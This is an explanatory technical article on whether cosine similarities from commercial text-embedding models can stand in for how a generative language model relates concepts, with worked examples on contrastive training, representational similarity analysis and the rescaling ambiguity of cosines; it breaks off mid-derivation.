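# Cosine similarity of text embeddings as a proxy for how a language model relates concepts

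## What is measured, and what it is taken to show

A text-embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text, from a single word to several pages, into a list of numbers. Its makers train it so that texts that count as matching get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are in direction. Companies sell these models for search, clustering and recommendation. Researchers also use them to embed the names of concepts, and take the cosine similarities between the names as a measure of how a language model relates those concepts.

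In a typical case, someone wants to know how a company's chat model relates birds, reptiles and tools. They send the three words to the same company's embedding service, get a list of numbers for each, and compute the cosine for each pair. Suppose the cosine is 0.60 for birds and reptiles, and 0.30 for either of them with tools. They then report that the chat model represents birds as closer to reptiles than to tools. This is probably true, but the chat model took no part in the measurement, so the evidence for the claim has to come from something other than the three cosines.

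Researchers have sensible reasons to use embeddings as a proxy. A chat model is a generative model, meaning a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and used to write text. The companies behind the best-known chat models do not let outsiders see the numbers inside them. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why older bias tests, which need a model's vectors, may no longer be usable. Embeddings are also very cheap. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists $0.13 per million tokens for the large model and $0.02 for the small one. At two tokens a word, embedding 5,000 nouns with the small model would cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

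Providers' wording also makes it seem natural to infer how a language model relates concepts from embedding similarity. OpenAI tells developers that its embeddings "measure the relatedness of text strings", and Google's *Embeddings* guide recommends cosine because direction "more accurately reflects conceptual closeness" than magnitude does. Neither statement is about a chat model. Anthropic states on its *Embeddings* page that it has no embedding model of its own and points customers to Voyage AI, so any embedding proxy for Claude must come from another company's model.

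Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *TouchAI*, used cosine similarity to test how well large language models capture the feel of fabrics. They embedded written descriptions of 20 textiles with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Forty participants felt pairs of hidden samples and described how the target in each pair differed from the reference. The system embedded the description, added that vector (at double weight) to the reference textile's vector, and guessed the textile with the highest cosine similarity to the sum. With up to five guesses per task, it succeeded in 18 of 80 tasks, or 22.5%, against 23.7% for random guessing. Zhong and colleagues present this as evidence about what LLMs grasp, and motivate the study with an example in which ChatGPT recommends a wool sweater that turns out too warm and coarse. However, no generative model made any of the guesses. The poor score might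 come from the embedding model, the vector addition or the participants' descriptions, and none of these seems to show what ChatGPT would have answered.

### Vectors and cosines

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on paper: (3, 4) runs three steps to the right and four up. OpenAI's small model returns 1,536 numbers for each text and its large one 3,072, which nobody can draw, though the arithmetic does not change. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

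$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Stretching the first arrow tenfold, to (30, 40), leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the dot product and the arrow's length both grow by a factor of ten. Cosine depends only on direction, and ranges from 1 for arrows in the same direction, through 0 for arrows at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), to −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

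Vector length rarely matters with commercial embeddings, because the provider has already standardized it. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, OpenAI scales every vector to length 1, so a plain dot product gives the cosine. Straight-line distance also ranks pairs identically, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is exactly 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*). Switching from cosine to distance with these vectors is therefore not an independent check.

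Google describes a cosine similarity of −1 as "opposite", which is correct for the directions of the vectors. Whether the meanings are also opposite depends on how the model's training arranged the vectors, and nothing in the formula makes "hot" and "cold" point in opposite directions. The formula also doesn't specify which model the vectors come from.

### One word, several vectors

The word "crane" names both a bird and a machine. If a generative model treats the word as a single token, it begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers for that token, called its token embedding. This lookup happens before the model processes the sentence, so "crane" has the same token embedding in "the heron and the crane" as in "the builder climbed the crane".

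The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the text that came before. The token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states for the two uses of "crane" can differ, because one follows a mention of a heron and the other a mention of a builder. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026). Each occurrence of "crane" therefore produces 32 hidden states in that model.

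After its final layer, the model predicts the next token using another vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding. It takes the dot product of the last hidden state with every unembedding and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If the text so far is "the tall grey wading bird was a", the hidden state at "a" should have a large dot product with the unembedding of "crane". The word "crane" has no hidden state yet because it has not appeared in the text. Some models use one table of vectors for both token embeddings and unembeddings, while others learn two. The dot product depends on the length of each unembedding, which the model therefore uses in its predictions but a cosine between unembeddings leaves out.

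Cosines taken from these different vectors need not agree. Schiekiera and colleagues exclude token embeddings from their analysis because these tend to reflect a word's surface identity more than its similarity to other words in context. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) tabulates the cosines between token embeddings in a range of models and finds that most are above zero in almost every model. The average is 0.32 in RoBERTa-large and 0.12 in T5-large, and values near −1 seem not to occur. This is a symptom of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in roughly the same direction, so a cosine of 0.3 may be no higher than average.

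A text-embedding model outputs one vector for a whole text, which is distinct from all of the above. The vector comes from a separate network with its own weights, usually after contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. This network also has token embeddings and hidden states, but the customer sees only the final vector. Providers also treat the embedding model as a separate product. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* page gives that model its own release date, April 22, 2026, and knowledge cutoff.

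Much of the confusion probably comes from using the word "embedding" for two different things. Zhong and colleagues justify their method by noting that the embedding model "plays a key role in the LLM architecture". That is true of the table of token embeddings, which every generative model needs. But text-embedding-3-small is not a component of GPT-4 or any other chat model, and GPT-4 does not use it to answer a question about denim.

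### From a cosine to a claim about a chat model

Even when a study examines the language model in question, "How similar does the model find birds and reptiles?" can refer to either internal or behavioural similarity. Internal similarity is the pattern of similarities among the model's hidden states for a set of concepts. Behavioural similarity is the pattern an experimenter infers from the model's answers, which may be ratings, choices or associations.

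Anyone can measure internal similarity directly in an open model. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) does so for 60 concepts in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI. The procedure passes positive and negative statements about each concept through the model, takes the difference between the resulting hidden states, averages the differences over all 28 layers, and computes cosines between the averages. Other choices at any of these steps might give different numbers, but the numbers do come from the model that the paper is about.

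Behavioural similarity can be measured from the model's text alone, by asking the model for a rating or having it sort words. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pair of names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words like "wedding" and "office", asked it to put one of the names beside each word, and counted the pairings. Cosine can also measure behaviour when the vectors are built from the model's answers. Schiekiera and colleagues repeatedly ask a model which words go with a cue, count how often it gives each answer, and take the cosine between the vectors of counts for two cues.

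It is easy to confuse the cosine between two embeddings with the model's grasp of how the concepts relate. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) studied whether language models separate properties that a thing has by virtue of its kind (airplanes have wings) from those it merely tends to have (airplanes have passengers). For six open models, including BERT and GPT-2, they treated the cosine between the vectors for "airplanes" and "have wings" as the model's truth judgment. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a rating from −3 to 3, using the prompt that people had received. Item by item, the cosines of the BERT-type models correlated with human judgments at between .21 and .28, the ratings of GPT-3.5 at .49 and those of GPT-4 at .61. Hu and colleagues read this as progress from older models to newer ones, and they may be right. But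 both the model and the measure changed between BERT and GPT-3.5, so the higher correlation could reflect a better grasp of the concepts or a better way of measuring it. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more reliable because both answered the same question.

So the researcher with the birds, the reptiles and the tools, who wants to end up with a statement about what a chat model will do, needs all of the following:

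- The text-embedding model arranges the concepts in much the same way as the generative model does.
- Cosine is a fair summary of that arrangement, so that a higher score between two vectors corresponds to greater internal similarity in the generative model.
- The generative model's internal similarity shapes its behaviour, so that concepts with similar hidden states get similar treatment in its answers.

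Using cosine similarity as a proxy for how a language model relates concepts requires that the embedding model group words as the language model does, that the cosine reflect how specific concepts are related, and that similar hidden states lead to similar answers. Each requirement can fail independently. Two networks trained for different purposes may group the same words differently. The cosine may mostly reflect a direction that all the vectors share. Two hidden states may also be close together but lead to different answers because of a small difference that barely changes the cosine. A researcher who cares only about internal similarity can drop the last requirement, but then can't justify predictions about what the model will say.

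If embedding cosines reliably predicted a chat model's answers, researchers could use them for that purpose without a theory of why they worked. Bai and colleagues tested this directly by comparing bias scores computed from text-embedding-3-small with scores from GPT-4's own word pairings. Across individual prompts the correlation was .36, which leaves about 87% of the variance unexplained. It rose to .72 when they averaged the prompts within each category. The embedding scores therefore carry some information about GPT-4, and more about broad categories than about single prompts. GPT-4's own pairings predicted its later biased decisions better than the embeddings did.

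### Human similarity and the comparison of tables

Testing whether embedding scores resemble human judgments is different from testing whether they resemble a chat model's, but studies often make the human comparison because the data already exist. Psychologists collect such data in several ways. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) used three of them on the same 30 concepts (15 tools, and 15 reptiles and amphibians).

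The most direct way to measure how similar people find two concepts is to ask them for ratings. Ten online workers rated all 435 possible pairs of thirty concepts on a scale from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). Ratings are simple to use, but each person decides for themselves what a 4 means.

A triplet task needs no scale, because people only choose which of two items is closer in meaning to a third, such as whether a cobra is more like a gecko or a chisel. Eighteen workers made 200 such choices each, 3,600 in all. An algorithm then placed the 30 words in a three-dimensional space so that the distances between them would reproduce the choices. The resulting map predicted 75% of the choices held back for testing, which was also how often people agreed with one another. Vectors can be tested the same way, also without a scale, by checking which option has the higher cosine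 with the target.

The remaining method involves no questions about similarity. For an earlier project, Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed features of each concept, and raters had checked which features applied to which concepts. Suresh and colleagues took two concepts to be similar when their features overlapped, and again used a cosine to measure the overlap.

The three maps agreed well. Distances from the feature lists accounted for 96% of the variation in distances from the triplets and 84% of the variation in distances from the ratings, and the figure between triplets and ratings was 72%. This is good evidence that human similarity is stable enough to serve as a benchmark, but a good part of the agreement may come from the division between animals and tools. All three maps separate these groups sharply, while only the map from the feature lists shows clear subtypes within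 them; the other two show comparatively little structure there. Any measure that can distinguish animals from tools will pick up the large division. Determining whether a gecko is nearer to a toad or to a crocodile is a harder test.

To compare people with a model, or a model's answers with its hidden states, one cannot line up the raw numbers. A rating of 5 and a cosine of 0.6 are in different units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing patterns. For each system, make a table with one similarity for every pair of items, then correlate the two tables across the pairs. In symbols, with *S* and *T* for the tables,

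$$r=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{S(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{T(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

where *i* < *j* simply means that each pair counts once. Here is the smallest case worth computing, with invented numbers:

| Pair | Embedding cosine | Human rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| birds, reptiles | 0.60 | 5 |
| birds, tools | 0.30 | 1 |
| reptiles, tools | 0.30 | 3 |

The cosines average 0.40 and differ from that mean by 0.20, −0.10 and −0.10. The ratings average 3 and differ from it by 2, −2 and 0. Multiplying the differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.60. Dividing by the product of the two columns' spreads (√0.06 × √8, or about 0.69) gives a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is high because both columns rank birds and reptiles highest. It is below 1 because the raters scored the two lower pairs differently, although those pairs have equal cosines.

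Adding 0.30 to every cosine in the table would leave the RSA score of 0.87 unchanged. This is a strength when the overall level of the cosines is an artifact of the model, but it also means that a high RSA score doesn't justify reading a single cosine as an amount of similarity. Three pairs are also far too few for a real study, because chance alone could produce a score of 0.87. Schiekiera and colleagues, who use RSA to compare models' behaviour with their hidden states, sample 500,000 pairs from a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns.

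### Where the habit comes from

Using the cosine between two word vectors to measure how a model relates the words made good sense when researchers began doing it. Suresh and colleagues trace the practice to latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method from around 1990 that built a vector for each word from the contexts in which it appeared in a large body of text. Researchers tested LSA on synonym questions from a standard English examination. They computed the cosine distance between the target word and each option, and counted the nearest option as the method's answer. This answer often matched the choice of native speakers.

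The word2vec models of 2013 learned their vectors differently, by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours, but the tests stayed much the same. Each word still had one vector, regardless of the sentence it appeared in. Neither kind of model could follow an instruction or rate a pair of words on a seven-point scale, so comparing vectors with human decisions was, as Suresh and colleagues put it, "just about the *only* way" to find out whether such a model resembled people. Studying the vectors was also nearly the same as studying the model, because the table of vectors was the model's useful output.

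Research on social bias adopted the same logic. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, is modeled on a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can, and faster responses are taken as a sign of closer association. It replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. A later version extended the method to sentences by inserting the words into deliberately bland templates, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025).

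Large generative models have many layers, so there is no single obvious vector for a word, and closed models don't expose their vectors at all. Many bias researchers therefore switched to prompts. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, call the vector-based approach problematic for modern models because the embeddings are hard to access, and favour collecting word associations from the models' outputs. Other researchers kept using cos similarity but got their vectors from an embedding service. Their studies use the same formula and the same kind of table as the earlier word2vec studies, but the vectors no longer come from the model under study. For example, a cosine from text-embedding-3-small may be offered as evidence about GPT-4.

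## How an embedding model differs from the generative model it is built on

Embedding models and chat models are separate products, but they are often built from the same base model. Developers now commonly make an embedding model by training an existing generative model further. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) adapts one of Alibaba's Qwen models in this way, and Xie (2026), in *OpenEmbed*, starts from Qwen3.5. The best argument for the proxy is that a chat model and an embedding model built from the same base may still arrange concepts in much the same way. Whether they do depends on how much the further training changes.

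Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes both generative and embedding models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built their largest embedding model from the version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Copies of the same base model can be trained further either to chat or to return a vector.

### Two training objectives

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. For a generative model, an example consists of the text so far, *S*, and the token *t* that actually comes next:

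$$L_{\text{next}}=-\log p(t\mid S)$$

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) uses the sentence "this sticker can be placed here". Suppose that after "this sticker can be" a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. It would be the same if the model had given the 0.2 and the 0.1 to "eaten" and "elected", because the loss depends only on the probability of the actual word. Any similarity between the hidden states for "put" and "placed" is a by-product. The two words occur in similar contexts and have similar continuations, so a model that handles them alike will usually predict better. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani tried rewarding a model directly for treating synonyms alike, using a loss that adds up the probabilities of all the synonyms. In this example, that loss would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.5.

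Training for conversation changes which outputs the model favours, but the model still works by giving probabilities to next tokens. The embedding copy gets a different kind of loss. Each example has a text *q*, a matching text *d*⁺, and several texts that do not match, which are usually just the matches belonging to other examples in the same batch. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the standard form:

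$$L_{\text{contrastive}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(q,d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The temperature, *τ*, is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. For example, suppose a matching text has a cosine of 0.8 and two other texts have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, dividing the cosines by 0.1 gives 8, 6 and 2, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 7. The match gets a probability of 2,981/3,392, or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. At a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give the match a probability of about 0.42 and a loss of about 0.86.

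Cosine is part of this loss, which is a good reason to use cosine with embedding models. But the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Subtracting 0.3 from all three cosines leaves the loss at 0.13, so training does not give a cosine of 0.6 a fixed meaning.

The training also pushes hardest on the closest wrong text. The push on each wrong text is proportional to its probability, which is 0.12 for the text with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and 0.002 for the one at 0.2, so the closer text gets about 55 times the push. If a batch contains "birds" and "reptiles", each paired with its own definition, the training pushes "birds" away from the definition of reptiles, and pushes harder if the two start out close, which next-token training doesn't do.

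Some texts labeled as mismatches in training are actually good matches, and developers try to exclude them. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba drop a labeled mismatch from the loss if its cosine similarity exceeds that of the true match by more than 0.1. A related text below that threshold is still treated as a mismatch.

### From many token vectors to one

Pooling turns a model's hidden states, one for every token, into a single vector for the whole text. Mean pooling, which Google uses in Gemini Embedding 2, averages the final layer's hidden states, so (2, 0) and (0, 4) become (1, 2). Alibaba's models instead add an end-of-text marker after the input and return the marker's final-layer hidden state. For the input "birds", they therefore return the hidden state of the marker, not of "birds", and this would be true even if contrastive training had changed nothing.

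Developers may also change the model's attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector takes in information from other tokens. In a generative model, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the crane lifted a beam", the hidden state for "crane" cannot reflect "beam" because "beam" comes later. Google lets attention run in both directions, so the hidden state for "crane" can reflect the whole sentence. The Qwen3 embedding models keep one-way attention, which limits them less because the marker comes last and can draw on everything before it.

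After pooling, Gemini Embedding 2 also multiplies the average by a table of weights to get a vector of 3,072 numbers. Those weights started from random values, so the model did not inherit this last step from Gemini.

Many embedding models also accept an instruction describing the purpose of the comparison. With Qwen3, the instruction is added to the query but not to the documents, so the word "birds" can get one vector as a query and another as a document. During text training, Google added short task labels such as "fact checking" to the queries, but randomly left them off so that the model would also work without them. Similarity in these models depends partly on the task, which a researcher who enters only category names may not have chosen.

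### The pairs decide what counts as similar

The pairs the developers supply, rather than the contrastive formula, determine what counts as a match. Pairing a sentence with its paraphrase teaches the model to disregard wording, and pairing it with its translation teaches it to disregard language. Pairing questions with answers teaches it to match texts that can differ in meaning. For example, "Which birds cannot fly?" and "ostriches and penguins" are a good match for a search engine, but few people would say they mean similar things.

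Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba used Qwen3-32B to write about 150 million text pairs for search, translation, classification and similarity of meaning. For the search pairs, they gave it a document and a description of someone who might look for that document, and had it write the query. They then selected about 12 million pairs, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7, for a second stage of training. The resulting model therefore draws on two Qwen3 models. Its weights come from the 8-billion-parameter base, and the pairs written by the larger Qwen3-32B influence which texts it embeds close together.

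Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, show how much the choice of training pairs matters. They trained an existing embedding model on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions from WordNet and Wiktionary, then tested whether it could find the right paraphrase of a short phrase among 4,000 candidates. For phrases like "red car", where the thing is both red and a car, the model ranked the right paraphrase first 40% of the time, up from 33% before this training. For phrases like "electric car", where the reader has to supply the link (powered by electricity), accuracy fell from 36% to 19%. Mohr and colleagues attribute this difference to the training pairs, which show which expressions name the same thing but not how the parts of a phrase relate. This explanation seems plausible, but each figure comes from a single training run.

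The effect was even larger with negation. Before the researchers' training, a correct definition scored higher than a negated one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on synonyms and definitions raised this to 53%, and adding deliberately wrong definitions as mismatches raised it to 98%. So whether "able to fly" and "not able to fly" get similar vectors may depend mostly on whether the training included such cases.

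### What the companies disclose

OpenAI says the least about where its embedding models come from. It announced both current models in January 2024, in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). The page for the smaller one, *text-embedding-3-small*, describes it as an improved version of "our ada embedding model" but doesn't identify a generative base. OpenAI does not appear to have said which network either model started from, how large that network was, or which training pairs it used.

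The models' age is also a problem. OpenAI still lists the large one as its most capable embedding model. In 2026 the company mistakenly told customers that it would retire the small one, then withdrew the notice, according to users in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a thread on its developer forum. Anyone who uses these models as a proxy for a chat model released in 2026 is relying on networks that are about two years older, or more.

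Google discloses more. The technical report for Gemini Embedding 2 says that the model started from Gemini's own weights, while Google's blog announcement says that it is "built on the Gemini architecture", which could mean only that it has the same design. The report doesn't give the version or size of the original Gemini model, and its closest hint is a citation of the Gemini 2.5 paper. Google averaged the weights from several training runs to get the final embedding model, so its weights don't match those of any single run, let alone those of a Gemini chat model.

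Alibaba says it built its Qwen3 embedding models on the 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* presents a later multimodal line. But knowing the base helps only if the chat model under study is built on it too. Alibaba's flagship chat model of November 2026, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to 可 (2026), in the Chinese business-news report *阿里巴巴发布新一代基座大模型Qwen4-Max；华为云发布并开源昇腾原生具身世界模型*. It is a generation newer than the largest Qwen3 embedding model and 300 times its size. The fact that Alibaba makes both models does not establish that they share any weights.

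Even when the base model is public, the rest of the embedding model's training may not be. Xie notes that companies offering the leading multimodal embedding models do not release their full training data, recipes and code. Xie publishes all three for OpenEmbed, including 51 million pairs from 122 datasets. Some embedding models also learn from models other than their base. *Ovis-Embedding* uses a method that transfers similarity structure from other expert models into the one being trained. A cosine from such a model may partly reflect similarities learned from those experts rather than from its base.

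### The same base before and after

Comparing a model with itself before and after contrastive training removes most of these unknowns. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained two generative models, with 160 million and 560 million parameters, on the same Romanian text and then turned both into embedding models. The larger model was better at predicting text, with a loss of 0.743 bits per byte against 0.887 for the smaller one. But when Rotaru averaged each model's hidden states to get text vectors, the larger model did worse. Its average similarity for unrelated texts was 98% of its average for matching texts, compared with 75% for the smaller model. Using its vectors to find the matching text among 48 candidates worked 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the smaller model and 2% by chance.

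Contrastive training eventually put the larger model ahead. After 10,000 steps the smaller model still led by 81% to 67%, but after 100,000 the larger one led by 98% to 96%. The final gap means little, because both models were close to the maximum on an easy test in which matching texts often shared wording. The starting gap is also hard to interpret, because the smaller model had seen about 3.5 times as much text per parameter, and Rotaru points out that a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of size. Still, the result shows that a better language model does not automatically have more informative cosines.

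Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani have a broader comparison, with nine bases from three families. They scored each by how well its cosines for pairs of sentences correlated with human ratings, averaged over nine test sets and multiplied by 100. They then gave every base the same contrastive training on 50,000 examples, each with a sentence, a second that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. The base's own weights stayed fixed, and the training adjusted only a small set of added ones. These are the scores for the smallest and largest base in each family:

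| Base | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.27 | 80.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.54 | 82.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.50 | 79.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.64 | 82.15 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 53.28 | 75.85 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.61 | 80.50 |

Llama 8B was 11 points ahead of Qwen 8B before contrastive training, but the two were 0.26 points apart afterwards. The original gap reflected how each model happened to arrange its hidden states more than how well it could perform after contrastive training.

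Damaged models also went through the same process. Each base model had one version trained on real synonyms and others trained on random words instead. Before contrastive training, the Qwen3 1.7B version trained on real synonyms scored 48.49, and the one trained with the most heavily weighted random words scored 18.94. After contrastive training, the two versions scored 79.77 and 79.90. Across all nine base models, versions of the same model that had been up to 30 points apart ended within 0.86 points of each other on this test.

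The random words may have scrambled only the surface of the model, so that contrastive training recovered existing knowledge, or the training may have imposed much the same arrangement on every version regardless of its starting point. The scores fit both explanations, and both are a problem for the proxy. If very different arrangements can lead to the same final score, then a good embedding model is not evidence that its base arranged concepts well, or in the same way as the embedding model does.

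Contrastive training can drastically change a model's answers. Sun and colleagues gave four chat models ordinary contrastive training and then tested them as chat models again. One of them, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell from 76% to zero on a set of school mathematics problems, from 69% to zero on a set of programming tasks, and from 69% to zero on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Random guessing would get some of the multiple-choice questions right, which suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, so we can't tell from the zeros how much it still knew. Its average score on embedding tasks rose from 45 to 54 over the same training.

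Training can avoid this loss. Sun and colleagues' own method has the model write a short analysis of each text, takes the embedding from that analysis, and uses the contrastive comparison as a reward. The Qwen3 model trained this way scored 57 on the embedding tasks and kept its other abilities. Its embeddings and answers come from the same weights. Commercial providers usually use one model for embedding and another for chat, so there is no guarantee that this is true of theirs.

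### How much of the base survives

Mohr and colleagues make the strongest case that contrastive training rearranges a model without adding to it, which they call recalibration rather than expansion. Effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a set of vectors uses, barely changed, from 247.0 before contrastive training to 247.2 after. Anisotropy fell from 0.126 to 0.012, and the share of terms whose correct definition ranked in the top ten rose from 55% to 65%.

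That description is probably fair for their experiment, but it supports the proxy less than it might seem to. Their starting model was already a contrastively trained sentence encoder, so they measured the effect of a second round of contrastive training, not of converting a generative model. The number of directions can also stay the same while there are large changes in which concepts are close together, as the "electric car" result shows. A version trained without the deliberately wrong definitions (and with slightly different pooling) found the right definitions just as often, although its anisotropy rose to 0.166. So two models can be equally good at a task but have different overall levels of cosine similarity.

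An embedding model nevertheless probably inherits a lot from its base model. Google describes starting from Gemini as, in effect, the embedding model's pre-training, and says it supplies "vast knowledge". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani used 50,000 examples, which are far too few to teach a network English, so most of their finished models' abilities must have come from the base models. Rotaru's models could match texts at well above chance before any contrastive training. In the table above, the largest base model in each family scores lower than the smallest before contrastive training and higher after it. This could be because larger base models had learned more but their raw cosines didn't reflect it, though a larger network might also just be better at learning the new task.

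The embedding model seems to retain the base's knowledge of words and the world quite well. The proxy works only if the embedding model also retains the base's pattern of similarities, so that concepts that were close in the generative model are still close. Scores on matching and rating tasks cannot establish this, because two models can get the same score while making different mistakes.

A direct test would use representational similarity analysis to compare Qwen3 8B with the chat model and the embedding model made from it. Each model would be used to compute a table of similarities among the same few hundred concepts. A high correlation between the tables would be encouraging but not sufficient, because tables from unrelated language models also correlate to some extent. The test therefore needs a second base model, such as Llama 8B, that goes through the same contrastive training. If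 the Qwen embedding model resembles the Qwen chat model more than the Llama embedding model does, it has kept something particular to Qwen. If the two embedding models resemble each other more than either resembles its own base, the training pairs have affected the similarities more than the choice of base model has. Anyone with the hardware could run this test on open models, but for the closed models of OpenAI and Google, outsiders would have to compare the embeddings with the chat models' answers instead.

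## Why the same model can yield different cosines

In some models, it is possible to change the internal vectors so that the cosines between them change drastically while every prediction stays exactly the same. The model's behaviour then cannot determine which set of cosines is right. Comparing a chat model's table of similarities with an embedding model's table assumes that each model has one definite table, which is false for these models.

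### Rescaling a recommender system

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for matrix factorization, a simple method for recommending things such as films. It gives each user and each film a vector, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two users have the vectors (6, 2) and (6, −2), and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). A user's score for a film is the dot product of their vectors, so the scores for the two films are 8 and 4 for the first user, and 4 and 8 for the second. The cosine between the films is 0. If we double the first entry of both film vectors and halve the first entry of both user vectors, all four scores stay the same, because the doubling and halving cancel in every dot product. But the film vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine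 rises to 0.6. Doing the same to the second entries instead would make the cosine −0.6.

The general argument is just as short. Let *X* be a table of which users chose which items. Training looks for two matrices, *A* and *B*, that make *XAB*ᵀ as close as possible to *X*. The rows of *XA* are the user vectors and the rows of *B* are the item vectors. Let *D* be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, which multiplies each dimension by a number of its own. Replacing *A* with *AD* and *B* with *BD*⁻¹ changes nothing in the predictions:

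$$X(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = XADD^{-1}B^\top = XAB^\top$$

The dot products between items do change, from *BB*ᵀ to *BD*⁻²*B*ᵀ. Cosine then divides by the vectors' lengths, but this rescales each vector as a whole, so it can't undo changes to individual dimensions.

Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the regularizer, a penalty on large numbers that helps to stop a model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty:

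$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

The upper objective penalizes only the product *AB*ᵀ, in which *D* cancels, so neither the data nor the objective favours one set of cosines over another. The lower objective penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so rescaling changes the penalty. The table below shows this for the two users and two films. The predicted scores are the same in all four rows.

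| User vectors | Film vectors | Cosine between films | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2), (6, −2) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0 | 84 |
| (3, 2), (3, −2) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0.6 | 36 |
| (6, 1), (6, −1) | (1, 2), (1, −2) | −0.6 | 84 |
| (√6, √2), (√6, −√2) | (√6, √2), (√6, −√2) | 0.5 | 32 |

No other way of producing these scores has a sum below 32, so separate penalties would fix the cosine between the films at 0.5. (Rotating all the vectors together is still allowed, but rotation doesn't affect cosines.)

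When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of *D* gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, even though the model's recommendations are as good as before. Steck and colleagues call this result "bizarre" and show that another permitted choice of *D* gives the same items very different similarities.

Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the ambiguous objective predicted new data better than the one with separate penalties. Separate penalties give unique cosines, but these are not necessarily good measures of meaning, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best available.

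Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items, with the items in five known clusters and each item represented by a vector of 50 numbers. Three moderate rescalings of one solution gave visibly different maps of item similarity, and separate penalties gave a fourth. They judged the maps by eye and did not score them against the true clusters, so the simulation illustrates how much the cosines can vary but not which are most accurate.

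### Shifting every unembedding

Language models have a similar freedom at their output, where the dot product of the last hidden state, *h*, with a token's unembedding, *u*, gives that token's score. The function that turns the scores into probabilities is called the softmax:

$$p(i\mid h)=\frac{e^{h\cdot u_i}}{\sum_j e^{h\cdot u_j}}$$

Now add the same vector *v* to every unembedding. Each score rises by *h*·*v*, so the numerator and every term in the denominator get multiplied by the same factor, which cancels:

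$$\frac{e^{h\cdot(u_i+v)}}{\sum_j e^{h\cdot(u_j+v)}}=\frac{e^{h\cdot v}\,e^{h\cdot u_i}}{e^{h\cdot v}\sum_j e^{h\cdot u_j}}=p(i\mid h)$$

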